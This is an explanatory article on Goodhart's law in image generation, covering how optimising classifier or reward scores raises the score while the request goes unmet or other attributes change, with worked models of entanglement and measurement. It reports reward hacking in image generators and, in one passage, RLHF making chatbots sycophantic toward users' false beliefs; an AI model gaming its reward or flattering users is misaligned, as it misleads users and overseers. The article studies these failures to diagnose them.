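# Goodhart's law in generative models: raising a classifier score while other attributes change

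## What it means to optimise a score, and how that can mislead

Generative image models create or edit pictures, and people often steer them by using a second model to score each picture, for example on whether it shows a smile or how well it matches a sentence. An optimisation procedure then pushes the generator towards higher scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a score tends to become a worse guide once people try to raise it. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a small case in *FASTER*, where they asked an image editor to add sunglasses. Optimisation raised the picture's CLIPScore from 0.223 to 0.356 but added no sunglasses. A different objective in the same system added visible sunglasses, but that picture scored only 0.271.

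CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text. A model named CLIP turns each of them into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. CLIPScore is a proxy score, a number that stands in for what the user wants, and CLIP is the guiding model, the one whose score the procedure optimises. Published values use two scales. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the metric, rescales the cosine for readability, and the formula in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) multiplies it by 2.5. Zhou and colleagues report the plain cosine, so their 0.356 would be 0.89 on the other scale. The absolute value means little on either scale because, as *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, similarities of this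 kind serve to rank candidates, and their values fall in a narrow range.

The ranking failed in the sunglasses example. Zhou and colleagues use this single picture to motivate the objective that worked, but they do not identify what the optimisation changed instead of the sunglasses. The example therefore shows that a score can rise substantially without the request being met, but it does not explain how this happens.

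### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, which he later reprinted as a chapter, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984): "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was citing Keith Hoskin.

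Goodhart's own wording fits image models better, because it describes what happens to a relationship under pressure, whereas the popular wording suggests that the measure stops working altogether. CLIPScore correctly ranked the picture with sunglasses above the original, and failed only on the picture that the procedure had optimised to raise its score.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal $G$ and its proxy metric $M$ under optimisation. They distinguish four mechanisms. The most basic, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect metric, $M = G + \text{noise}$. Selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. If the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any excess over the mean score is noise,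 and selecting more carefully does not remove it.

Extremal effects arise when the search reaches states unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. A smile classifier that works on photographs may behave quite differently on pictures that no camera would produce. Causal effects arise when somebody acts on the metric, or on something upstream of it, without moving the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. Adversarial effects, finally, need a second party with aims of its own, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. That last mechanism has little bearing on an optimisation procedure with no aim besides the score. (It also has nothing to do with "adversarial examples", the standard name for inputs that exploit a classifier's errors, which come up below.)

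### Classifiers, diffusion models and edits

A classifier takes a picture and returns one number per label, the logit, which has no upper or lower limit. For a yes-or-no label such as "smiling", the function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a logit $z$ into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. With many labels, the probability of each is its $e^{z}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z}$ over all labels. The probability flattens out near 1, but the logit has no ceiling, so a procedure that works on the logit can always raise the score further. Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, raised the average logit of a chosen class from 4.9 to 24.9 by gradient ascent, changing the picture step by step in whichever direction raises the number fastest. Reward models work similarly, giving each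 picture a single unbounded score for quality or appeal. ImageReward, a common one, predicts which pictures people will prefer.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, the developer takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, giving $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$, with less picture and more noise as $t$ grows. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a picture remains. Each prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise. This estimate is blurry in the early steps. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, one of the two generators used in FASTER, predict a velocity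 instead of the noise but also move gradually from noise to a picture.

An image edit starts from an existing picture, the anchor image, and has to change a target attribute (sunglasses, a smile) while everything else stays put. Zhou and colleagues write the aim as a distribution over possible outputs $y$ for an anchor image $s$:

$$\pi_s(y) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp[-\alpha D(s,y) + \beta\, r(y)]$$

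The first factor favours pictures that the pretrained generator finds likely, $D$ penalises distance from the anchor image, and $r$ is the proxy score. $D$ is half the squared difference between a picture and the anchor in the generator's compressed representation. It measures only the size of the change, so a new hairstyle and a pair of sunglasses receive the same penalty if both move the representation equally far.

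Some early editors built on GANs, an older family of generators than diffusion models, also put the proxy inside the objective. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes editors of this kind that minimised $1 - \cos(\Delta E_I, \Delta E_T)$, where $\Delta E_I$ is the change in the picture's CLIP embedding and $\Delta E_T$ is the change in the text's. The edit should therefore change the picture's embedding in the same direction as the text's.

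### Three ways to apply pressure

Guidance acts while the picture forms. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, start from the identity

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right is the direction the diffusion model would follow without guidance. The second is the direction that makes the label $y$ more probable, and the guidance weight multiplies it. In classifier guidance, the second term comes from a classifier trained on noisy pictures. Training-free guidance avoids training that classifier by feeding the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ to an ordinary one. Classifier-free guidance replaces the classifier with a diffusion model trained with the label or prompt as an input.

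The objective that produced the sunglasses borrows from classifier-free guidance. It compares the generator's predictions under two descriptions, one of the source picture and one of the desired result, and moves the picture towards the second. Maximising this score can also fail. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on a picture of a puppy at low noise levels, it tended to produce local artefacts instead of sunglasses.

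Search leaves the generator unchanged and looks for high-scoring outputs. The simplest version draws many pictures and keeps the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and under the equal-variance assumption above, half of that gain is noise. More elaborate versions discard and duplicate candidates partway through sampling, or optimise the random starting noise. *MIRA* (2025) reports that 50 steps of an existing noise-optimisation method produced an overly white, unrealistic picture when the prompt was for a black animal and the reward was for brightness. FASTER is closest to a search. It trains a small network for each picture and request, and keeps the large generator frozen.

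Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, often by reinforcement learning, and so affects every picture the model makes afterwards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual rewards: models of aesthetic appeal and human preference, object detectors that check for the requested objects, and language models that score how well the picture matches the prompt. Each captures part of what people want. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy worsens performance on the true objective.

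### Three failures with the same high score

An image can get a high score from patterns that mean nothing to a person. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They tried random changes to one colour value at a time, keeping only those that raised the canvas's CLIP similarity to a caption, such as one for a photo of an Irish water spaniel. After 50,000 tries, they had altered about 0.3% of the values, leaving a few hundred specks. The average similarity was 0.331, against 0.267 for real photographs of the named things and 0.176 for the untouched canvas. The same number of random specks had almost no effect on the score. When they blended a speckled canvas with the matching photograph, the score often dropped sharply before recovering, so the specks are not a faint version of what the photograph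 shows.

The same thing happens to real pictures. Chang and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise CLIPScore on 300 text-guided face edits. The score doubled, from 0.176 to 0.357, but ImageReward barely changed, from −0.240 to −0.233. ImageReward is also a proxy, but it should have risen if the edits had really matched the requests better. Shen and colleagues found that guidance with an ordinary classifier could reach a low classification loss for "indigo bird" in a run that failed to produce an indigo bird.

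Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier's output can jump in response to tiny changes in its input, and that training on noisy pictures smooths out those jumps. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) extends the analysis to what the diffusion model predicts. Under its assumptions about how sensitive each network is, models that predict noise are far more vulnerable than models that predict the clean picture directly.

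An accurate classifier can still have misleading gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Robust classifiers, which train on deliberately perturbed pictures, have gradients that match what people see more closely. Chang and colleagues saw this benefit in the experiment that raised a class logit from 4.9 to 24.9. They used a robust classifier, and the separately measured CLIPScore for the new class also rose, from 0.145 to 0.191.

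**Loss of quality or variety.** Here the picture visibly gets worse. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent raised ImageReward from 0.15 to 1.91 while a separate aesthetic score fell from 6.05 to 5.58. The pictures stayed mostly the same apart from severe artefacts, so one edit can fail in two ways at once. When Zhou and colleagues increased the reward strength, ImageReward barely improved on moderate settings and three other scores got worse as optimisation went on, though they averaged only three pictures. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases where scores rise while people rate the images lower. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions generators that paste huge text across a picture to satisfy a reward for legible text.

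A model's outputs can lose variety even when each one looks acceptable on its own. *PAST* (2026) lists lost diversity among the effects of reinforcement learning on image generators. *What to Edit Next* (2026) reports figures for a related task, in which a model writes suggestions for editing images rather than generating them. With a click-prediction model as the only learned reward, the average score rose by 2.46 in 160 training steps. By then, essentially the same generic suggestion appeared for 99.9% of the images. Repetition within any single list of suggestions was only 0.1%, so a reviewer who checked one list at a time would not have noticed the repetition across images.

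*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" that leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque. The classifier had probably come to rely on the watermark because it was correlated with smiling. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the metric is $M = G + X$ plus noise, where $G$ is the goal and $X$ is a second cause of the metric, and the optimisation raised $X$.

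Watermarks are easy to recognise as irrelevant, but other cases involve attributes that belong in a face. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) found that an existing editor, when used to turn "young" into "old", put dark patches on some women's chins, and traced them to the association between beards and age among the men in the data. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) shows one editor shifting a person's gaze while adding a smile, and others altering eyeglasses while ageing a face. In both papers, these examples were selected to show the flaws of rival methods, so they are evidence that such changes happen, but not of how often. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an example from its own method, in which an edit towards "male" removes make-up but keeps long hair, because make-up is more strongly correlated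 with that label in the training photographs.

Correlated change is the main subject from here on, because the checks that expose the other failures can miss it. Scoring the images with a second, unrelated model often reveals meaningless specks, and looking at a batch of outputs usually reveals ruined or repetitive pictures. But a face that has lost its make-up can still be a good photograph, and a second classifier trained on the same photographs may well score it higher too. An edit meant to add fluid to a chest X-ray can also alter other findings, and most viewers would not know where to look for those changes. The problem also affects fine-tuned generators, since optimising a reward model for general appeal can change who is pictured.

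Researchers can study this failure by creating it deliberately. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of celebrity photographs so that the mark correlates with smiling. The experimenters then know in advance which attribute is spurious, which nobody knows with make-up, beards or age.

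## Why a score rises through attributes it was not meant to measure

An edit towards "male" can remove a person's make-up because of entanglement, a link between two attributes that makes changing one tend to change the other. In classifier entanglement, the classifier responds to make-up itself, so removing make-up raises the score directly. In generator entanglement, make-up disappears even if the classifier ignores it, because the generator learned from photographs in which few men wear any. A better classifier fixes only classifier entanglement. A simple model of each kind predicts how large the side effect should be.

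### A classifier that responds to the wrong attribute

Take a picture that two numbers describe: $z_t$ for the target attribute and $z_o$ for an off-target attribute, one that should stay as it was. The guiding model's score is

$$s = z_t + \rho z_o$$

where $\rho$ is the weight that the classifier wrongly gives to the off-target attribute. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, uses a score of this form in a synthetic test of a chest X-ray benchmark.

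An editor that changes the picture as little as possible looks for the step $(a, b)$ in $(z_t, z_o)$ with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ that still raises the score by 1, so that $a + \rho b = 1$. The shortest step runs along the gradient of the score, $(1, \rho)$, which gives

$$(a, b) = \frac{(1, \rho)}{1 + \rho^2}$$

The off-target attribute contributes $\rho b = \rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$ of the gain.

| $\rho$ | Change in target | Change in off-target attribute | Off-target share of the gain |
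|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% |

The off-target attribute moves by 0.4 at both $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2$, but the target moves four times as far at $\rho = 0.5$. Someone who measured only the off-target change or only the score would rate the two edits as equally good.

A clean edit, with a step of $(1, 0)$, is always available, but it is longer than the mixed one. At $\rho = 2$ the mixed step has a length of 0.45 and the clean step a length of 1, so a penalty on the size of the change favours the mixed step.

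The result also depends on how the editor measures distance. If a given change in the off-target attribute counts for half its length, the best step at $\rho = 0.5$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$ and the off-target share rises from 20% to 50%. Changes to attributes that alter few pixels, or that barely affect the generator's compressed representation, add little to the measured distance. Real classifiers are not linear, but the same calculation applies to each small step of gradient ascent, with a $\rho$ that varies from picture to picture.

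A classifier can acquire a large $\rho$ simply by being accurate. Suppose the target and off-target attributes each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6 in the training photographs. The classifier observes the off-target attribute exactly, but observes the target with added noise that also has a variance of 1. The linear prediction of $z_t$ with the smallest mean squared error then gives a weight of 0.39 to the noisy observation and 0.37 to the off-target attribute, so $\rho$ is about 0.94 and 47% of any gain is off-target. With a quarter of the noise variance, $\rho$ drops to 0.23 and the off-target share to 5%. The risk is therefore greatest for targets that are faint or ambiguous in the picture, because that is where the correlated attribute improves accuracy most.

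*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. It splits a learned reward into a true and a spurious component, and shows that the spurious one can dominate as optimisation becomes more aggressive. Optimising a reward that looked predictive in training can even lower the true acceptance rate of the outputs if the two components are less correlated in use.

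### Correlated data move attributes that the score ignores

Now let the score be perfect, $s = z_t$, and let $p(x)$ be the distribution of pictures that the generator makes. A standard model of optimisation pressure reweights this distribution in favour of high scores:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{\beta s}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the pressure, $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the original distribution, and $Z$ keeps the total probability at 1. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, steer image generators towards this distribution. They prove that, of all distributions that reach a given average score, it is the closest to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Any side effect in this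 model therefore occurs even when the distribution changes as little as possible to reach that score.

The average of an attribute $v$ under the new distribution is $\mathbb{E}_\beta[v] = \mathbb{E}_0[v e^{\beta s}]/\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta s}]$. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_\beta[v] = \mathbb{E}_\beta[v s] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[v]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(v, s)$$

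Every attribute that covaries with the score moves, whether or not the classifier responds to it. Setting $v = s$ turns the covariance into the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the score cannot fall. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if the user's real goal has zero or negative covariance with the proxy over some range of optimization pressure, the proxy rises there while the goal stalls or falls.

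Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the total change for language models, $\mathrm{Cov}_0(v, e^{\beta s})/Z(\beta)$. They use it to explain why training on human preferences can make chatbots agree more often with users' false beliefs. The formula is not specific to text. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, apply the same identity to diffusion and flow models, replacing $v$ with the real goal to work out how much a proxy can improve that goal.

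If the target attribute $z_t$ and another attribute $z_o$ have a joint normal distribution, each with a variance of 1 and correlated at 0.6, reweighting by $e^{\beta z_t}$ shifts the average of $z_t$ by $\beta$ and the average of $z_o$ by $0.6\beta$, and leaves the spread unchanged. Raising the target by 2 standard deviations therefore raises the other attribute by 1.2, even though the score measures the target perfectly.

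The generator can raise the target attribute alone here too. A picture that differs from the average only in having the target raised by 2 is about a third as likely as one in which the other attribute has also risen by 1.2. Both pictures get the same score, so the reweighting does not change their relative odds.

Selection has the same effect as reweighting. If the highest-scoring of 100 pictures is 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, an attribute that correlates with the score at 0.6 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its own average in that picture.

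In image editing, a penalty for moving away from the anchor image weakens the effect of the correlation in the data. If we add a penalty of $\alpha$ times half the squared change in the two attributes to the example above, raising the target by 2 moves the other attribute by 0.73 with $\alpha = 1$ and by 0.16 with $\alpha = 10$, compared with 1.2 without the penalty. But $\beta$ has to rise from 2 to 4.4 and 23, respectively. As the penalty grows, the correlation matters less and less, and the edit approaches the smallest step that raises the score, $(1, \rho)/(1+\rho^2)$ for each unit of score. Staying close to the anchor thus reduces generator entanglement but not classifier entanglement, and the much larger $\beta$ increases the effect of any other flaws in the classifier.

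The covariance can also change sign as pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues note that a few outputs with very high rewards can reverse the direction of a shift. For example, suppose a tenth of a generator's pictures have some unwanted feature. The pictures without it all score 0. Of those with it, one in ten scores 4 and the rest score −1, so on average the feature lowers the score. At $\beta = 0.1$ the feature becomes slightly rarer, at 9.7% of pictures, so a check at that pressure would miss the later increase. The share is back to 10% near $\beta = 0.3$, then reaches 39% at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 2$.

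### Why guidance only approximates this

Best-of-$N$ selection reweights the generator's distribution exactly, though by a power of each picture's rank instead of an exponential of its score. However, *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from the reweighted distribution people usually cite to justify it, in which the score is the logarithm of the label's probability.

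Exact sampling from the reweighted distribution would involve reweighting the finished pictures, adding noise to the result, and following the gradient of that noisy distribution. Guidance instead adds noise to the original distribution and then reweights it separately at each noise level. Because the order of these two steps changes the result, guidance does not sample the reweighted distribution exactly.

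Chidambaram and colleagues show how guidance differs from reweighting, using two classes of picture that never overlap. Every picture in the desired class already has a label probability of 1, so reweighting has no effect within the class, whatever the guidance weight. But guidance pushes samples towards the edge of the class farthest from the other one. In one dimension, with the classes on intervals either side of zero, a large weight puts nearly all samples close to the far end of the interval. This happens because the classes overlap at high noise, where moving away from the other class still makes the label more probable, and the finished picture keeps that displacement. If smiling and non-smiling faces behave similarly, strong guidance will exaggerate whatever separates the two groups of photographs, which may include features other than the mouth.

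The proof covers simple cases with two classes. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in many dimensions and finds that samples concentrate at the edges only for what it calls surface classes. In one dimension with two classes, every class is a surface class.

Chidambaram and colleagues also construct cases in which an arbitrarily small error in the network's predictions sends samples outside the range of real data once the guidance weight is large enough. The guided path moves past the edge of the data before returning, and a small error while it is outside can stop it from returning.

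Guidance with a reward model has a related problem. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) gives the exact correction as the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_1)} \mid x_t]$, where $r$ is the reward, $x_t$ is the noisy picture, and the average is over all the finished pictures $x_1$ that could come from it. Estimates of this gradient are biased, and they can vary a lot because rare pictures with high rewards dominate the average. Training-free guidance instead scores a single blurry estimate of the finished picture and uses the gradient of that score. The two gradients generally differ, but they agree for normally distributed data and a linear score, so the figure of 1.2 still holds in that case.

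According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), later analyses describe the guided distribution using a correction that accumulates along the whole denoising path and has no closed formula. The covariance is therefore useful for finding the attributes most at risk, but it does not reliably predict exactly how far guidance will move them. It also omits the amplification that occurs when one guidance weight multiplies several attributes at once.

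### Proxies that leave attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete proxy necessarily does harm. In their model, $L$ attributes, each with a minimum value, describe the state of the world, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C \le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The optimiser maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

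If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This follows because, if one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition for a disaster. If the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is closed and bounded for every $u$, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Loosely, the condition is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources.

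Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is then 10, but it can reach 14.1 if diversity and well-being drop to zero, because revenue and engagement can then rise to about 7.1 each. This lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

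An image editor meets few of these assumptions. The theorem assumes that more of every attribute is always better, whereas the user wants most attributes to stay as they were. Counting "similarity to the original hairstyle" as an attribute gets around this problem. But the theorem also requires attributes to compete for a limited resource, and adding a smile to a face does not require changing the hairstyle. If the editor limits the total change to the picture, preserving the hairstyle leaves more of the allowed change for the smile.

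The theorem also requires that the proxy not depend on the omitted attributes at all. A classifier with $\rho > 0$ does depend on them, and so does an objective like FASTER's, through its distance penalty. Finally, the theorem describes optimisation in the limit, but most editors stop after a fixed number of steps.

Fine-tuned generators are a closer match because the shares of different kinds of picture in their output must add up to 100%, so more of one kind means less of another. If the reward leaves out variety, nothing stops variety from falling to its minimum. The model that wrote near-identical editing suggestions came close to that minimum.

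The same paper also shows that if the optimiser holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This simpler result is more useful for a single edit, and it is the theoretical case for constraining off-target attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to apply, because the set of attributes to hold constant is presumably large and unknown.

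### Which variant of Goodhart's law is this?

Classifier entanglement, as with the watermark, is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause". If the optimiser only selects from pictures the generator makes anyway, the extra cause acts much like noise, and the effect is regressional. If the optimiser alters the off-target attribute to raise the score, the effect is causal.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post behind the paper, gives a test for causal effects, which vanish when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce a high value. For images, the test compares guided pictures with the best of many unguided ones at the same score. Both groups will probably show some off-target change, since selection also favours attributes that correlate with the score. The causal part is whatever guidance adds beyond that. The specks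 on the nearly blank canvas are an extreme case, because no ordinary generator would have drawn them, and selection cannot produce a picture to which the generator gives zero probability.

When the generator entangles attributes but the score measures the target perfectly, a Goodhart effect occurs only if the goal includes leaving everything else unchanged. The goal then depends on an attribute that does not affect the score, which is the reverse of the case above and the situation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. Suppose that an edit is worth $z_t - z_o^2$ to the user, and that $z_o$ rises by 0.6 for each unit of $z_t$. The edit's value peaks when the target has risen by 1.4 and returns to zero at 2.8, although the score still measures the target perfectly.

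Extremal effects can add to either kind of entanglement. Garrabrant notes that they disappear for correlated normal variables, so the figures of 1.2 and 0.73 include none, and real side effects could be worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, over-optimising can harm the goal instead of merely failing to help it.

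Not everyone accepts these categories. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by what somebody got wrong about the causes: which variables affect which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of the random part. Deciding whether to replace a classifier or a generator does not require settling this disagreement.

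### Swapping one model at a time

The practical test is to change the guiding model while keeping the generator, and then to change the generator while keeping the guiding model. If both kinds of entanglement are present and the attributes are normally distributed, reweighting moves the off-target attribute by

$$\frac{r + \rho}{1 + r\rho}$$

for each unit of change in the target, where $r$ is the correlation in the generator's output. (This happens to be the formula for adding velocities in special relativity.) With $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$, the model predicts:

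| Guiding model | Generator | Off-target change per unit of target change |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the off-target attribute | Attributes correlated | 0.85 |
| Ignores it | Attributes correlated | 0.60 |
| Responds to it | Attributes uncorrelated | 0.50 |
| Ignores it | Attributes uncorrelated | 0 |

The two effects are not additive, since 0.60 and 0.50 would sum to 1.10. A fall in the side effect after swapping one model therefore shows that the model contributed, but not how much.

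The comparison has to be made at equal change in the target attribute, measured by an evaluator that played no part in the optimisation. Equal guidance weights or equal scores are not enough, because two classifiers can put their logits on quite different scales. Some editors alter a picture whatever the request, so it also helps to run each generator on the same anchor images with no change requested and subtract any resulting change from the measurements.

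A swap that makes no difference is harder to interpret. Two classifiers trained on the same celebrity photographs may both respond to make-up, and two generators trained on them may both have the same correlation. The replacement should differ in the relevant way, as would a classifier trained on as many smiling faces with make-up as without. The generator can also be checked without a swap, by sampling a few thousand pictures without guidance, scoring both attributes with the evaluator, and fitting a line. The slope, 0.6 in the example, estimates how far the off-target attribute would move per unit of the target under a perfect score.

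Existing experiments rarely include both swaps. *Beyond Target Scores* gives all of its editors the same generator, while Gourabathina and colleagues run the same judge with two generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. One of their tests asks for edits towards and away from stereotypes, such as changing a bricklayer's gender, and records the gap between the success rates in the two directions. When they picked the best of eight edits, the gap was 7.0 percentage points with the older generator and 4.3 with the newer one. With the best of four, the older generator had the smaller gap, 1.8 points compared with 5.8. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 57 and 69 pairs of edits, so each of these differences comes down to two or three edits, too few to show whether changing the generator mattered.

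## Setting up the measurement: what may change, and how to tell that it did

Swapping the generator or the guiding model can show where a side effect comes from, but only once someone has decided which changes count as side effects. An edit that adds a smile may reasonably part the lips, since many people open their mouths a little when they smile, but adding make-up would be a side effect. Deciding this before looking at any edited pictures helps, because afterwards almost any change can seem natural.

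### What may change

Every measurable attribute is either the target, a legitimate consequence of changing the target, or something that must stay fixed. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, give the example of adding make-up to a face. The output of a lipstick classifier may change, because lipstick is a kind of make-up, but the output of a smile classifier should stay the same.

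| Target | Legitimate consequences | Must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up | Lipstick | Smile, glasses, hairstyle |
| Smile | Parted lips, raised cheeks | Make-up, glasses, apparent age |
| Fluid around the lungs | Rounded angle between ribs and diaphragm, blurred edge of the diaphragm | Pacemaker, tubes, lettering |

The X-ray signs in the last row come from *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), in which Kumar, Fathi and colleagues deliberately selected X-rays so that fluid usually appeared with medical devices. A device such as a pacemaker was visible in the X-rays of 91% of the patients with fluid and 9% of the healthy people. Should an edit that adds fluid to one of these X-rays also add a pacemaker?

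Which attributes may change depends on what the picture is for. In simulation, the picture should be typical of its new label, so if nine in ten patients with fluid have a device, nine in ten X-rays simulated with fluid should show one. This is the right goal for someone generating training data that must match a real hospital's patients, or for someone who wants to see how a missing child might look at forty. An aged face that kept the child's hairline would be a poor prediction, even though the edit changed less.

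The aim of control is to change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone, which makes it suitable for experiments. For example, to find out whether a diagnostic model responds to the fluid or to the pacemaker, a researcher needs pairs of X-rays that differ only in the fluid. Simulated X-rays would contain the same correlation between fluid and pacemakers that made the question hard to answer.

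Simulation can mean two things, because attributes can be correlated without one causing the other. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, separate the possibilities with causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An atomic intervention sets one variable and updates whatever depends on it, so raising a person's age also greys their hair, but greying their hair doesn't change their age. A partial intervention changes one attribute and holds the others at their original values, which is control. Reweighting a generator's output by a score, as in the previous section, follows correlations in both directions, so a request for grey hair would also raise the average age of the people pictured.

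How much the other attribute should change depends on the goal. In the earlier example of two attributes that correlate at 0.6, raising the target by 2 standard deviations should move the other attribute by 1.2 standard deviations if the goal is to simulate the data, and by 0 if the goal is control. If an editor moves it by 1.8, the excess is 0.6 for simulation and 1.8 for control. An editor that leaves it unchanged has no error for control but falls 1.2 short for simulation.

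Much of the literature on measurement aims to explain classifiers. Researchers edit a picture until a classifier changes its decision, to learn what the classifier responds to, and call the result a counterfactual explanation. A change in make-up is then a finding about the classifier, so measures designed for explanation can rank editors in the opposite order from the one a user would want.

### Edits with a known answer

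Nobody has a photograph of the same face at the same instant with and without a smile, so there is usually nothing to compare an edit with. A few edits do have a known answer, though. Write $f(x, a, a^*)$ for the editor's output, where $x$ is the anchor image, $a$ its current attributes and $a^*$ the requested ones, and let $A$ be an evaluator that reads the attributes off a picture. Monteiro and colleagues start from three properties that hold in every causal model:

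$$\text{Composition:}\quad f(x, a, a) = x$$
$$\text{Effectiveness:}\quad A\big(f(x, a, a^*)\big) = a^*$$
$$\text{Reversibility:}\quad f\big(f(x, a, a^*), a^*, a\big) = x$$

Composition requires a null edit, which requests the attributes the picture already has, to leave the picture unchanged. Effectiveness requires the evaluator's predictions to match the requested values. Reversibility requires an edit followed by its opposite to restore the original. Real editors meet these requirements only approximately, so an audit reports the size of the error. For example, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the absolute difference in pixel values to measure this error for a diffusion editor's null and reverse edits.

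Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on handwritten digits that they had coloured in different hues. They included two useless editors for comparison. One returned the picture unchanged, and the other generated a new picture from the requested labels without using the original.

| Editor | Distance after a null edit | Correct digit after a digit edit | Hue error after a digit edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
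| Returns the original | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| Draws a fresh picture | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 1.6 |

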